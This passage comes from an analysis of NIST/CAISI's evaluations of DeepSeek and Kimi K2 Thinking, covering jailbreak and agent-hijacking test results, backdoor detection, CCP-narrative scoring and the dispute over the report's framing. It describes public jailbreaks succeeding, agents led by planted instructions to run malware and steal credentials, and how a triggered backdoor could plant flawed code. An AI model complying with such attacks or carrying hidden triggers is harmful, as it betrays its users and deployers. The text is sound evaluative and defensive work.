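Even the American rates could be too high for an agent that reads a lot of text from strangers. If each attack had an independent 4 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 25 times would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.96²⁵) of succeeding at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because some attacks hardly ever work on a particular model, however often the attacker repeats them. In the January experiments, CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.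 If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to almost 100 percent. An attacker who can send many emails for free still has a much higher chance of success than the single-attempt rate.

### How the jailbreak test worked

CAISI's jailbreak test used openly malicious requests in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. This makes the results easier to interpret, because reasonable developers have much less room to disagree about how a model should respond when the user states a plan to commit a crime. Many other questions about computer security could come from either a criminal or someone defending a network, and reasonable developers disagree about how many of them a model should answer.

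A jailbreak adds text that disguises such a request or gives the model an apparent reason to comply. NIST described the technique as common, and Ticong reports that CAISI used publicly available jailbreak prompts. R1-0528's 94 percent is a serious result because an attacker would have needed little skill to repeat the test. Since the prompts were public, DeepSeek could also have found them and trained its model to resist them.

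The 8 percent figure for the American models is harder to interpret because NIST did not explain how CAISI chose the jailbreaking technique. If CAISI used one jailbreak for every model, another might have worked much better on GPT-5 or Opus 4. If it tried several and kept the most effective one for each model, as it did in its 2026 tests, 8 percent would be closer to what an attacker relying on public jailbreaks could achieve. Either way, the figure would not cover an attacker who wrote a new jailbreak for a particular American model.

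NIST also gave no figures for the same requests without a jailbreak. DeepSeek's models might have refused nearly all of them when asked plainly, or they might have answered many of them anyway. A developer would need to make existing refusals harder to bypass in the first case and teach the model to refuse in the second.

According to NIST, R1-0528 "responded to" 94 percent of the requests, and Ticong describes the DeepSeek answers as detailed. But a detailed answer can be wrong, and a model can comply while giving little that a criminal could use. For this reason, by July 2026 CAISI was measuring how much relevant detail each answer contained as well as whether the model complied. The 2025 percentages are therefore better evidence of how often the models complied than of how much harm their answers could cause.

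CAISI described the evaluation's results as preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. These limitations do not undermine the main jailbreaking result. Even if CAISI had wrongly graded a third of R1-0528's answers as compliant, the model would still have helped with more than 60 percent of the requests.

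### System-level safeguards and gpt-oss

CAISI may have tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 with their providers' filters on, while DeepSeek's downloaded weights had none. NIST did not specify in its announcement which system-level safeguards were on. CAISI left them on in July 2026, but it may not have done the same in September 2025.

If the filters were on in 2025, the 8 percent reflects both the model's own refusals and any blocking of requests or answers by separate filtering software. Some filters cover only particular subjects, so they might have stopped many of the biology requests but few of the phishing requests. Filters could also have helped in the hijacking test by detecting planted instructions before the model acted on them.

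The best way to resolve this uncertainty is to look at OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which, like DeepSeek's weights, come without a provider's filters. If DeepSeek's models did badly without filters and the gpt-oss models did well, the lack of filters could not fully explain DeepSeek's results.

According to CAISI's full report, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests when CAISI used a well-known jailbreak, but neither the American frontier models nor gpt-oss did. So gpt-oss complied with at most 50 percent of them. Its rate was probably much lower, because NIST gives a compliance rate of 8 percent for "U.S. reference models", which seems to include gpt-oss. If that figure is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything.

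OpenAI had therefore trained a downloadable model, gpt-oss, that resisted this attack much better than DeepSeek's did. That does not mean gpt-oss is hard to jailbreak in general. Cisco later tested four versions of it and found that attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded far more often than single prompts. An attacker who used more turns than CAISI did might have narrowed the gap between the models.

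The hijacking results for gpt-oss were less impressive. In the full report, CAISI says only that it matched or exceeded the robustness of the DeepSeek models. That wording suggests gpt-oss did not have a large lead, and it may have been no better than R1-0528. If so, the 12-fold gap was between two closed American models and all the open-weight models in the test, both American and Chinese.

Several things could explain such a pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their best closed models harder against hijacking because customers were already using them as agents. Filters may have caught some attacks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were also more capable models, so they may have been better at telling a user's request from text in an email. CAISI's comparison cannot separate these explanations, and only the filter explanation depends on how CAISI accessed the models.

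In its headings, NIST describes DeepSeek's models as more susceptible to hijacking than "frontier U.S. models" but more susceptible to jailbreaking than "U.S. models", which reflects the difference between the two tests. CAISI was similarly careful in a later post about hijacking, where it compared DeepSeek's models with "leading U.S. models". But NIST left the gpt-oss hijacking result out of its announcement. For a company that had to run an agent on its own servers, that was the most important result. On the available evidence, switching from R1-0528 to gpt-oss would have made the company's chatbot much harder to jailbreak but might have done little to protect its agents.

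### Other tests of DeepSeek's models

Security companies had tested R1 soon after its release in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its evaluation. Fortune (2025) reported that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, which blocked none, in the test that CSIS later cited. The same attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and a model that blocked 6 percent of such prompts would have about a one in 20 chance of blocking none. The difference between the jailbreak success rates that Cisco found for R1 (100 percent) and CAISI found for R1-0528 (94 percent) is therefore not clear evidence that DeepSeek improved the model's safeguards between January and May.

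Other testers got lower figures for the same model. The security firm Enkrypt AI obtained harmful content from R1 in 45 percent of its tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, found it fairly easy to make DeepSeek break its rules and give advice on stealing data and writing phishing emails. Axios noted that American models were also susceptible to such attacks.

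The difference between 45 and 100 percent probably comes more from the tests than from R1. Testers choose different requests and jailbreaks, and they disagree about when an answer counts as harmful, so CAISI's 94 percent is not a fixed property of R1-0528. The gap between R1 and American models also depends on which American models a tester includes. R1 did far worse than o1-preview in Cisco's test, but the same attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 86 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. CAISI found a much clearer divide eight months later, with newer American models and different requests.

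DeepSeek's models may have done poorly because the company put little effort into this part of training. In Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*, a researcher named Capitella, whose own test also gave R1 a poor score, said the company had "neglected safety and security training" and had probably concentrated on performance benchmarks instead. CAISI's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek more than doubled its score on SWE-Bench Verified between January and August, but V3.1, which earned the higher score, was not its most secure model. However, the results do not show how DeepSeek spent its time or money, and a company could also try hard to train refusals and fail.

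### Weak safeguards and hidden malicious behaviour

The tests are good evidence that DeepSeek's weights resist attack poorly, but it is harder to say how dangerous a product built on them would be. CAISI tested the weights without extra protection, while a company can add filters to check prompts and answers and can limit what an agent can do. An agent that can read emails but not send them cannot email a login code to a stranger, whichever model it runs on. If the agent needs to send emails, the company can require a person to approve each one. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI urged developers to choose models that resist manipulation and to add safeguards like these.

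These measures cost money and can fail, so a model that resists attacks on its own is still useful. A small company that downloads V3.1 and connects it directly to its email system would be taking a serious risk. CAISI did not measure how much a competent security team could reduce that risk.

A company can also retrain the weights. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. Retraining can also make a model less safe, since someone with the right skills could remove the refusals from gpt-oss. The difference between 94 and 8 percent therefore matters most to a business that offers the public a chatbot on unmodified weights, and much less for stopping a criminal who has powerful hardware and knows how to change a model.

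CAISI's tests of downloaded weights would not have detected security failures in DeepSeek's own servers. In January 2025, for example, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet with users' chat histories and secret keys in it, Axios reported.

The Commerce Department had told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, but NIST reported no test for them in the DeepSeek evaluation. In the hijacking tests, agents ran malware and stole credentials because CAISI had planted instructions telling them to. This suggests that the model was easy to hijack, not that DeepSeek had secretly trained it to attack its users. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, correctly points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors.

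CAISI's results do not rule out backdoors either. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so a model with one could behave normally through thousands of ordinary tests. A model's record on jailbreaks does not show whether it has a backdoor, because a developer that wanted to hide one could still train the model to refuse malicious requests. To search for a backdoor, a tester would need to vary possible triggers, such as names, dates and political subjects, and look for changes in behaviour that the task does not explain. For example, a model might write secure code for most customers but leave a flaw in code for a particular government agency.

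Searching for triggers is difficult because the possibilities are practically unlimited. Access to the weights helps because a tester can run as many trials as its computing resources allow, without the developer's knowledge, and can study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. CAISI had the weights of all three DeepSeek models.

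## September to December 2025: political narratives, adoption and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI had been ordered to examine malign foreign influence as well as security flaws, so its September 2025 evaluation included a test of political bias. CAISI asked the models about China and checked whether their answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models. The underlying rates were low, especially in English. CAISI used a larger version of the test in its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking and found that the model's answers depended heavily on the language of the question.

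### How CAISI scored political answers

The September test had 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI asked them in English and Chinese. NIST did not say in its announcement who wrote the questions.

The State Department may have been one of the federal agencies that helped CAISI build its private benchmarks. In July 2025, Reuters reported on a memo about a joint project of State and Commerce Department officials (republished by The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*). The officials asked Chinese models standard lists of questions in English and Chinese, and recorded whether each model engaged with a question and, if so, how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and used a similar method, but NIST did not mention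 the earlier project in its announcement.

NIST explained the scoring in December, when it introduced the name "CCP alignment score" for the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with per question. CAISI attached "narrative flags" to the questions, which seem to be the talking points that a grader looks for. If a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown had four flags, a model that endorsed only one, such as the claim that the army's action was necessary for stability, would score 25 percent on that question. CAISI then averages the scores over all the questions. A model could therefore score 25 percent overall by endorsing one of four talking points in every answer, or by endorsing all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest.

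The grader has to distinguish between describing a position ("Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China") and endorsing it ("Taiwan is part of China"). NIST did not say in either announcement whether people or an AI model made these judgements. If CAISI put every question to all seven models in both languages, it had 2,660 answers to grade, so it may well have used an AI model. That would be reasonable if people checked a sample of the grades.

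NIST calls models with high alignment scores "censored", which is slightly misleading. A refusal contains no talking points, so by NIST's definition it would seem to score zero, the same as a frank answer. A model that refused every sensitive question could therefore look uncensored. The China Media Project (2025) had pointed out in February that Chinese propaganda involves more than censorship. The Party's own term is "guiding public opinion", which includes promoting the official account as well as removing others, and CAISI's score measures this kind of guidance.

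Some Chinese models often refuse requests involving claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark for information operations, included 50 factually grounded claims of this kind, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. The larger V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. The officials in the Reuters memo had avoided this problem by recording engagement separately.

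### What "four times as many" amounts to

Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5 percent of its English responses and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and four to six times as high in Chinese. NIST's ratio of four covers DeepSeek's models as a group, so it probably averages over differences between models and languages.

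In English, V3.1 and the American models differed by only two or three percentage points. NIST's ratio matches these figures, but it could easily lead readers to think that DeepSeek's models repeat propaganda most of the time. The American rate is also so low that small grading errors would change the ratio considerably. If the grader wrongly flagged one answer in a hundred for every model, V3.1's true rate in Chinese would be 11 percent and the American rate about 1.5 percent, a ratio of about seven.

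Other testers had also found that DeepSeek's models favoured the Party. In written answers published by U.S. Congress (2025), a witness whose team had compared R1 with Anthropic's Claude models reported that R1 "consistently exhibited pro-CCP bias". Using data from the non-profit SpeechMap, the China Media Project (2025) reported in June that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. When asked about sensitive subjects, R1-0528 often gave stock answers like those in state media.

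CAISI reached the same conclusion about R1-0528. In December, NIST called it the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, so V3.1 was less censored even though it came out three months later. V3.1 therefore seems to be an exception to the trend described in the memo that Reuters saw, which said each new version of the Chinese models had shown more signs of censorship.

Ticong reasonably concludes that the bias is in the weights, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models without the company's filters. But the bias a customer sees may also depend on which company hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not.

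### Kimi K2 Thinking's capabilities

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month, and NIST published the results on December 12. NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and took it as a sign that a growing number of Chinese companies could build models at the open-weight frontier. NIST also described the model as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1 in all fields, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning".

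The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The American column gives the higher score of GPT-5 and Opus 4.

| Benchmark | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Change in points | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 36.7 | 50.5 | +13.8 | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 73.5 (GPT-5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8 | 56.2 | +1.4 | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.0 | 89.3 | +0.3 | 90.2 (Opus 4) |
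| MMMLU | 82.2 | 83.2 | +1.0 | 87.7 (GPT-5) |
| GPQA | 79.3 | 83.8 | +4.5 | 86.9 (GPT-5) |
| SMT 2025 | 86.2 | 93.1 | +6.9 | 91.8 (GPT-5) |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6 | 84.3 | +6.7 | 91.9 (GPT-5) |

The average gain was 4.3 points, so "modest" is a fair description. But the three largest gains were all in cyber and mathematics, the two fields that NIST singled out. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 38 percent more tasks than V3.1. On SMT, it got 6.9 percent of problems wrong, half of V3.1's 13.8 percent. NIST may have meant that the improvement was mainly in these two fields, but most readers would probably take its sentence to mean that the improvement was especially small there.

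However, these gains come from only about two tasks on CVE-Bench, four on SMT and two on OTIS-AIME. Cybench, the larger of the two cyber tests, showed no improvement. The table therefore gives little reason to think that Kimi K2 Thinking was much better at hacking than V3.1, but it does not support NIST's emphasis on how little had changed in cyber and mathematics.

NIST was right that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks, by 7 to 34 points. But Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests, and its SMT score was the highest in NIST's table, though it led GPT-5 by less than one problem. NIST described GPT-5 and Opus 4 as older models by then, so the table does not show how far Kimi K2 Thinking was behind the best American models of December 2025.

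Kimi K2 Thinking also beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, one more than V3.1 had, and remained behind only on Cybench.

### Twenty-six percent in Chinese, seven in English

For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI added Spanish and Arabic to the narrative test and used more questions and narrative flags. The model's CCP alignment score was about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, but 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST also charted the scores of GPT-5, R1 and Qwen3-Next-80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

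NIST warned that these scores are not directly comparable with those from September. V3.1's 12 percent in Chinese and Kimi K2 Thinking's 26 percent do not establish that Moonshot's model repeated twice as much propaganda, because the new questions may have been more likely to produce talking points and V3.1 was not in the December chart. Comparisons within that chart are sounder because CAISI used the same questions for all the models.

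Kimi K2 Thinking's score was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English, about the same ratio as between DeepSeek's models and the American ones in September. Averaging the scores across languages would have hidden the difference. The Chinese-language score matters most to Chinese speakers outside the mainland, who have a wider choice of models and may not expect answers that reflect the Chinese government's position.

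American models also favour China more when the question is in Chinese. *Model Audit*, a website that compares models' answers to the same political questions in both languages, found this for every commercial model it covered, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Part of the difference between languages may therefore come from the Chinese text in these models' training data. That would not explain why Chinese models agree with the Party more than American models do in the same language.

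The low scores in Spanish and Arabic may also give too favourable a picture. The think tank CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in many countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes the model did not mention the country it was asked about. The effect was weakest in English. CAISI's September questions were all about China, so they could not have revealed this behaviour. CEIAS may have tested a different version of Kimi, and it used a different measure, so its results do not directly contradict CAISI's.

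### Vals AI's more mixed picture

Ozerov (2026) tested Chinese, American and other models with hundreds of free-response questions about China in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for Vals AI, which evaluates AI models. An answer had a "pro-China lean" if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sided with government authority on a question of values. This definition is broader than CAISI's September category of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, because a positive statement about China can be true. Ozerov scored answers from −1 to +1 and let readers choose how to count refusals, which deals with the main weakness in CAISI's score.

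Chinese models generally leaned further toward Beijing, but they overlapped a lot with American ones. Ozerov's chart appears to rank the models from most to least pro-China, with DeepSeek R1 first and Kimi K3 fourth. Three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, are above the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro. Some Chinese models were openly critical of China. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive.

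Like CAISI, Ozerov got more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when they were told that a company in the United States had deployed them, or when they were connected to software for coding agents. If CAISI gave its models no such context, its scores may overstate how pro-China the models would be for an American company that tells them where they are working.

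Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. It made them much more likely to identify the question as a test and to reason about the expected answer. Free-response questions were therefore a good choice by CAISI, even though they are harder to grade.

Bias also appeared in some tasks that were only loosely related to politics, where models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Users may expect a slanted answer about Tiananmen, but probably not a slanted map or table of sales by country. For most businesses, this seems a more realistic risk than a chatbot's answers about the Party, and a list of direct political questions would miss it.

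### Safety, reliability or influence

A false answer about Chinese history is mainly a reliability problem. It matters a great deal to a school or a news service, but very little to a company that uses the model to fix software. An alignment score can help customers like schools and news services choose a model, especially if the score is for the language their users speak. A false answer is only indirectly a safety problem, because the harm comes from people believing it, and CAISI did not test whether anyone did.

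CAISI's test shows only that the models sometimes repeat claims made by Chinese state media. To measure influence, CAISI would also have needed to know how many people ask models about these subjects and how much the answers change their views. Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers worry models could make state media more persuasive by disguising where its claims come from. This is plausible because readers may distrust a Chinese state newspaper but accept the same claim from a chatbot.

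How serious the problem looks also depends on the measure. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive subjects, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. CAISI would probably have given some of those evasive answers a score of zero, so a Chinese model that looks mostly harmless on its measure can look mostly unreliable on Aleph Alpha's.

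Influence could also spread through models that other developers build from Chinese ones, but the evidence is divided. The company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. However, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance. The results may differ because CTGT trained a separate model, whereas a developer who adapts downloaded weights starts with everything the original model learned. Ozerov's results fit this explanation, since adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen were less pro-China but still sometimes gave the original model's answers.

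### No counterpart for American narratives

CAISI asked all the models the same questions, so its results can support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat CCP narratives more often than the American models it tested. The results cannot show that Chinese models are more politically biased in general, because CAISI did not report a similar test of US government narratives. If a Chinese agency tested the same models only on misleading claims by the US government and found that the American ones repeated four times as many, its finding could be just as accurate as CAISI's, but neither finding would show which country's models were more biased overall.

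There is good reason to look at China first, because Beijing openly requires Chinese models to uphold "core socialist values" and the US has no equivalent rule. But political bias can also come from sources other than governments. In July 2025, after Elon Musk announced changes to xAI's chatbot Grok, it began endorsing Hitler. CAISI did not test any of xAI's models, so the low rate it found for American models may not apply to them.

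*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a fairer design. It paired each of 32 questions about subjects sensitive to the Party with a similar question about another subject. It matched Tiananmen with Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the sensitive question but not its counterpart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered both questions in every pair neutrally.

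This is better evidence than CAISI's that some Chinese models treat China as a special case, because it rules out general caution about massacres or detention camps as the explanation. But the design still mainly tests whether models answer frankly about past events, which American officials today have little reason to deny. A counterpart to CAISI's test would need a list of misleading claims the US government makes now. A US agency is unlikely to publish one, so an independent tester would probably have to write it.

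In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked answers for anti-American sentiment as well as Chinese propaganda. They put 1,200 questions to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. But both measures detect bias against the US or in favour of China, so a model biased in favour of the US would score well.

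A test that covers several governments can also reveal faults in American models. Fortune reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. American models sometimes behaved as if those countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere, which the Board called "censorship-by-proxy". CAISI could have found the same problem if it had asked about Thailand or Saudi Arabia as well as China.

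### What the adoption figures measure

CAISI also tried to measure how widely people were using Chinese models. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. That starting point makes the increase look larger, because DeepSeek released R1 that month. NIST did not say whether it was comparing monthly downloads or running totals, which can keep rising even if interest is falling.

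CAISI also had some evidence of actual use. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. That was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the models' traffic, and its customers are mostly developers, who may choose models differently from other users.

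In their first months on Hugging Face, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many downloads as R1 and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. Size probably explains some of the gap with gpt-oss. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good personal computer, while Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, needs a powerful server.

A download count does not show how many people use a model. A company can download the weights once and serve millions of customers, while a developer's automated testing system may download the same files every day. The count also excludes people who use Kimi through Moonshot's website or API. Kimi K2 Thinking could therefore have had many more users than its download count suggests, though nothing in CAISI's figures indicates that it did.

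Download figures also miss much of what happens to a model afterwards, because developers can adapt it and publish the result under another name. Daily Security Review reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the major American providers combined. Many of these versions may have hardly any users, so this count could overstate adoption, just as download figures could understate it.

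The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) had the same difficulty when it investigated the use of Chinese models with the House select committee on the CCP. In seven months, the committees gathered documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track because a renamed model can be built into another product without any mention of its origin. The committees favour American alternatives and have an interest in making the problem look large, but they are right that the data are incomplete. To estimate how many people might see the political answers that CAISI measured, a researcher would need to know which products contain these models, what their customers ask, and in which language.

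## The dispute over the DeepSeek report's framing

NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation on September 30, 2025, with a quote near the top from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Some developers of open-weight models thought CAISI had misrepresented DeepSeek to protect American companies, while several politicians and analysts in Washington thought the report had confirmed what they already believed about Chinese AI.

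The two sides were often arguing about different things. CAISI's numbers could be right even if it had chosen what to measure with American interests in mind, and Lutnick could have exaggerated the results of a sound evaluation. Most of the numbers are right, but the choice of what to measure was not neutral, and Lutnick's statement went well beyond what CAISI had found.

### Lutnick's statement and CAISI's findings

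Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for hacking, where GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of the Cybench tasks and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40 percent. But it is wrong for general knowledge and science, where V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and slightly ahead of Opus 4 on GPQA.

Lutnick was more careful in a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, writing that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering", which matches CAISI's results. But he also warned against "allowing our adversaries to control AI". DeepSeek has some control over people who use its app, because it can change the model or cut off their access. CAISI tested a copy of the weights on someone else's server, where DeepSeek can do neither. DeepSeek can influence that copy only through the training it has already done.

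The phrase "foreign AI" was also too broad. All the foreign models in the evaluation came from one Chinese company, so the results are not evidence about models from other foreign companies, such as France's Mistral. Whether relying on a foreign supplier is shortsighted also depends partly on trade and diplomacy, which benchmarks don't measure.

NIST made a similar mistake in its own part of the announcement, where it wrote that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The key findings below that statement give some support to the first three claims, although the claim about cost rests on a single pair of models. They do not support the claim about adoption, because the only key finding on that subject is that use of Chinese models had "greatly increased".

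CAISI may have based the claim on a chart in the full report that showed total downloads from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand (2025) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, an issue of their newsletter on open-weight models, that OpenAI came first in that chart because CAISI had counted old models such as GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its downloads are very weak evidence of which models people were choosing in 2025. Their own count, which leaves out models from before ChatGPT, differed greatly from CAISI's. They also removed sudden jumps in daily downloads, because some models had jumps of around 10 million that could distort the totals.

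NIST also wrote that the release of R1 had "driven adoption of PRC models across the AI ecosystem". The timing is consistent with that claim, but other Chinese models were also spreading. According to a news item on the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, developers had shared more modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face than Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had built between them. DeepSeek may have made Chinese models better known, but CAISI's download figures cannot distinguish that effect from Qwen's popularity.

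CAISI was more cautious in the full report. It described its findings as preliminary and limited to the domains it had tested, according to Daily Security Review, and acknowledged that its cost comparison was imperfect. NIST included none of these caveats in its one-page announcement, which far more people will have read than the 69-page report.

CAISI itself warned about national security in the report, writing that growing use of the models "may pose a risk to application developers, to consumers, and to US national security". NIST repeated this warning almost word for word. Lutnick changed "may pose a risk" to "is dangerous" and extended the warning from DeepSeek to foreign AI in general.

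Some news outlets then simplified the findings further. NIST's key finding was that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. MeriTalk reported that three DeepSeek models "fell behind four American AI models" on almost every benchmark. This is false, because V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks for which NIST later reprinted scores. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that OpenAI and Anthropic had beaten "Chinese models" on 19 benchmarks, although CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's. NIST made these errors more likely by writing "U.S. models" in its opening sentence without saying which ones.

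### The update of November 20

NIST's page now lists the announcement as updated on November 20, 2025, without explanation. Older copies show that NIST did not correct any findings or soften its language.

Mireles (2025) reproduced the announcement on October 8 in *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*, a post on a blog about intellectual property and finance. Its wording matches the current page from the first paragraph to the last key finding, including Lutnick's statement. The trade magazine Quality Digest reprinted the announcement on October 29 with light edits and the same figures.

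The update could have changed the three summary points at the top of the page, which neither copy includes. NIST could also have fixed a link or replaced the full report file. If it replaced the report, the main capability scores seem to have stayed the same. Two days after publication, Ticong gave V3.1's scores as 40 percent on Cybench and 55 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which match, after rounding, the figures NIST reprinted in December.

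Update lines are also common on NIST's website. The agency updated its Kimi K2 Thinking page four weeks after publishing it, again without giving a reason. The November 20 line is therefore poor evidence of a correction. Still, a short note on what had changed would have removed the doubt, and it is reasonable to expect one from an agency that sets measurement standards.

### Hartford's case against the report

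The most detailed attack on the evaluation came from Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and argued that its real purpose was to protect American companies from free competition. Hartford discloses at the end of the essay that he makes models such as Dolphin, which he describes as uncensored because they do not refuse requests as most commercial models do. He therefore knows a lot about running models locally, but he also has an interest in keeping open-weight models popular and will worry less than a bank would about a model that complies with almost any request.

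Hartford's main complaint is that NIST blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights. The app sends users' prompts to servers in China, which he accepts is a real problem. A local copy of the weights sends nothing to DeepSeek, and he invites readers to check this with network monitoring software.

Hartford is right about the data, but the security weaknesses that CAISI found exist in every unmodified copy, wherever it runs. His network test would miss them, because a hijacked agent can send a login code to an attacker without DeepSeek seeing it. His complaint is stronger against Lutnick's remark about adversaries controlling AI. NIST could have prevented some of the confusion by stating in the announcement that CAISI had not tested how the app handles data.

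Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce. NIST had said openly that some of the benchmarks were private. But many were public, including SWE-Bench Verified, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the AgentDojo framework for hijacking tests. How much the secrecy matters depends on the finding:

- **Hacking ability.** CAISI labels its version of CVE-Bench "internal", so other testers cannot repeat that test exactly. However, Cybench is public, and the gap there was slightly larger.
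- **Jailbreaking.** CAISI used public jailbreak prompts, according to Ticong, so another tester could try something similar on the same weights.
- **Political narratives.** CAISI made its own test because no standard one existed. The claim that DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading narratives therefore depends on questions and grading that outsiders cannot easily check.

Preventing developers from training on the answers is a good reason to hide hacking challenges. It is a weaker reason to hide political questions, because readers may disagree with CAISI about which statements are misleading. CAISI could have published a sample of questions, answers and grades and kept the rest private.

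Hartford's third complaint is that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models". This is false, because gpt-oss was one of the four American models CAISI tested. Elsewhere in the essay, Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without mentioning that CAISI found it much more resistant than DeepSeek's models. But he is right that Llama, Mistral and Falcon were missing. Including Meta's Llama might have made DeepSeek look less unusual, because one version of Llama had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's jailbreak test.

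He argues that a wider comparison would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers than closed ones. The gpt-oss results may support him on hijacking, but not on jailbreaking. CAISI evaluated only one American open-weight model, so it could not tell whether gpt-oss or DeepSeek was more typical of open models.

Finally, Hartford points out that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. He is right. The table covers his other claims.

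| Hartford's claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| CAISI found no backdoors or spyware | True, but NIST did not allege any in its announcement |
| CAISI said DeepSeek cost more "per token" and gave no method | False. CAISI compared the cost of completed tasks, explained its choice of models and defined its token measure in an appendix |
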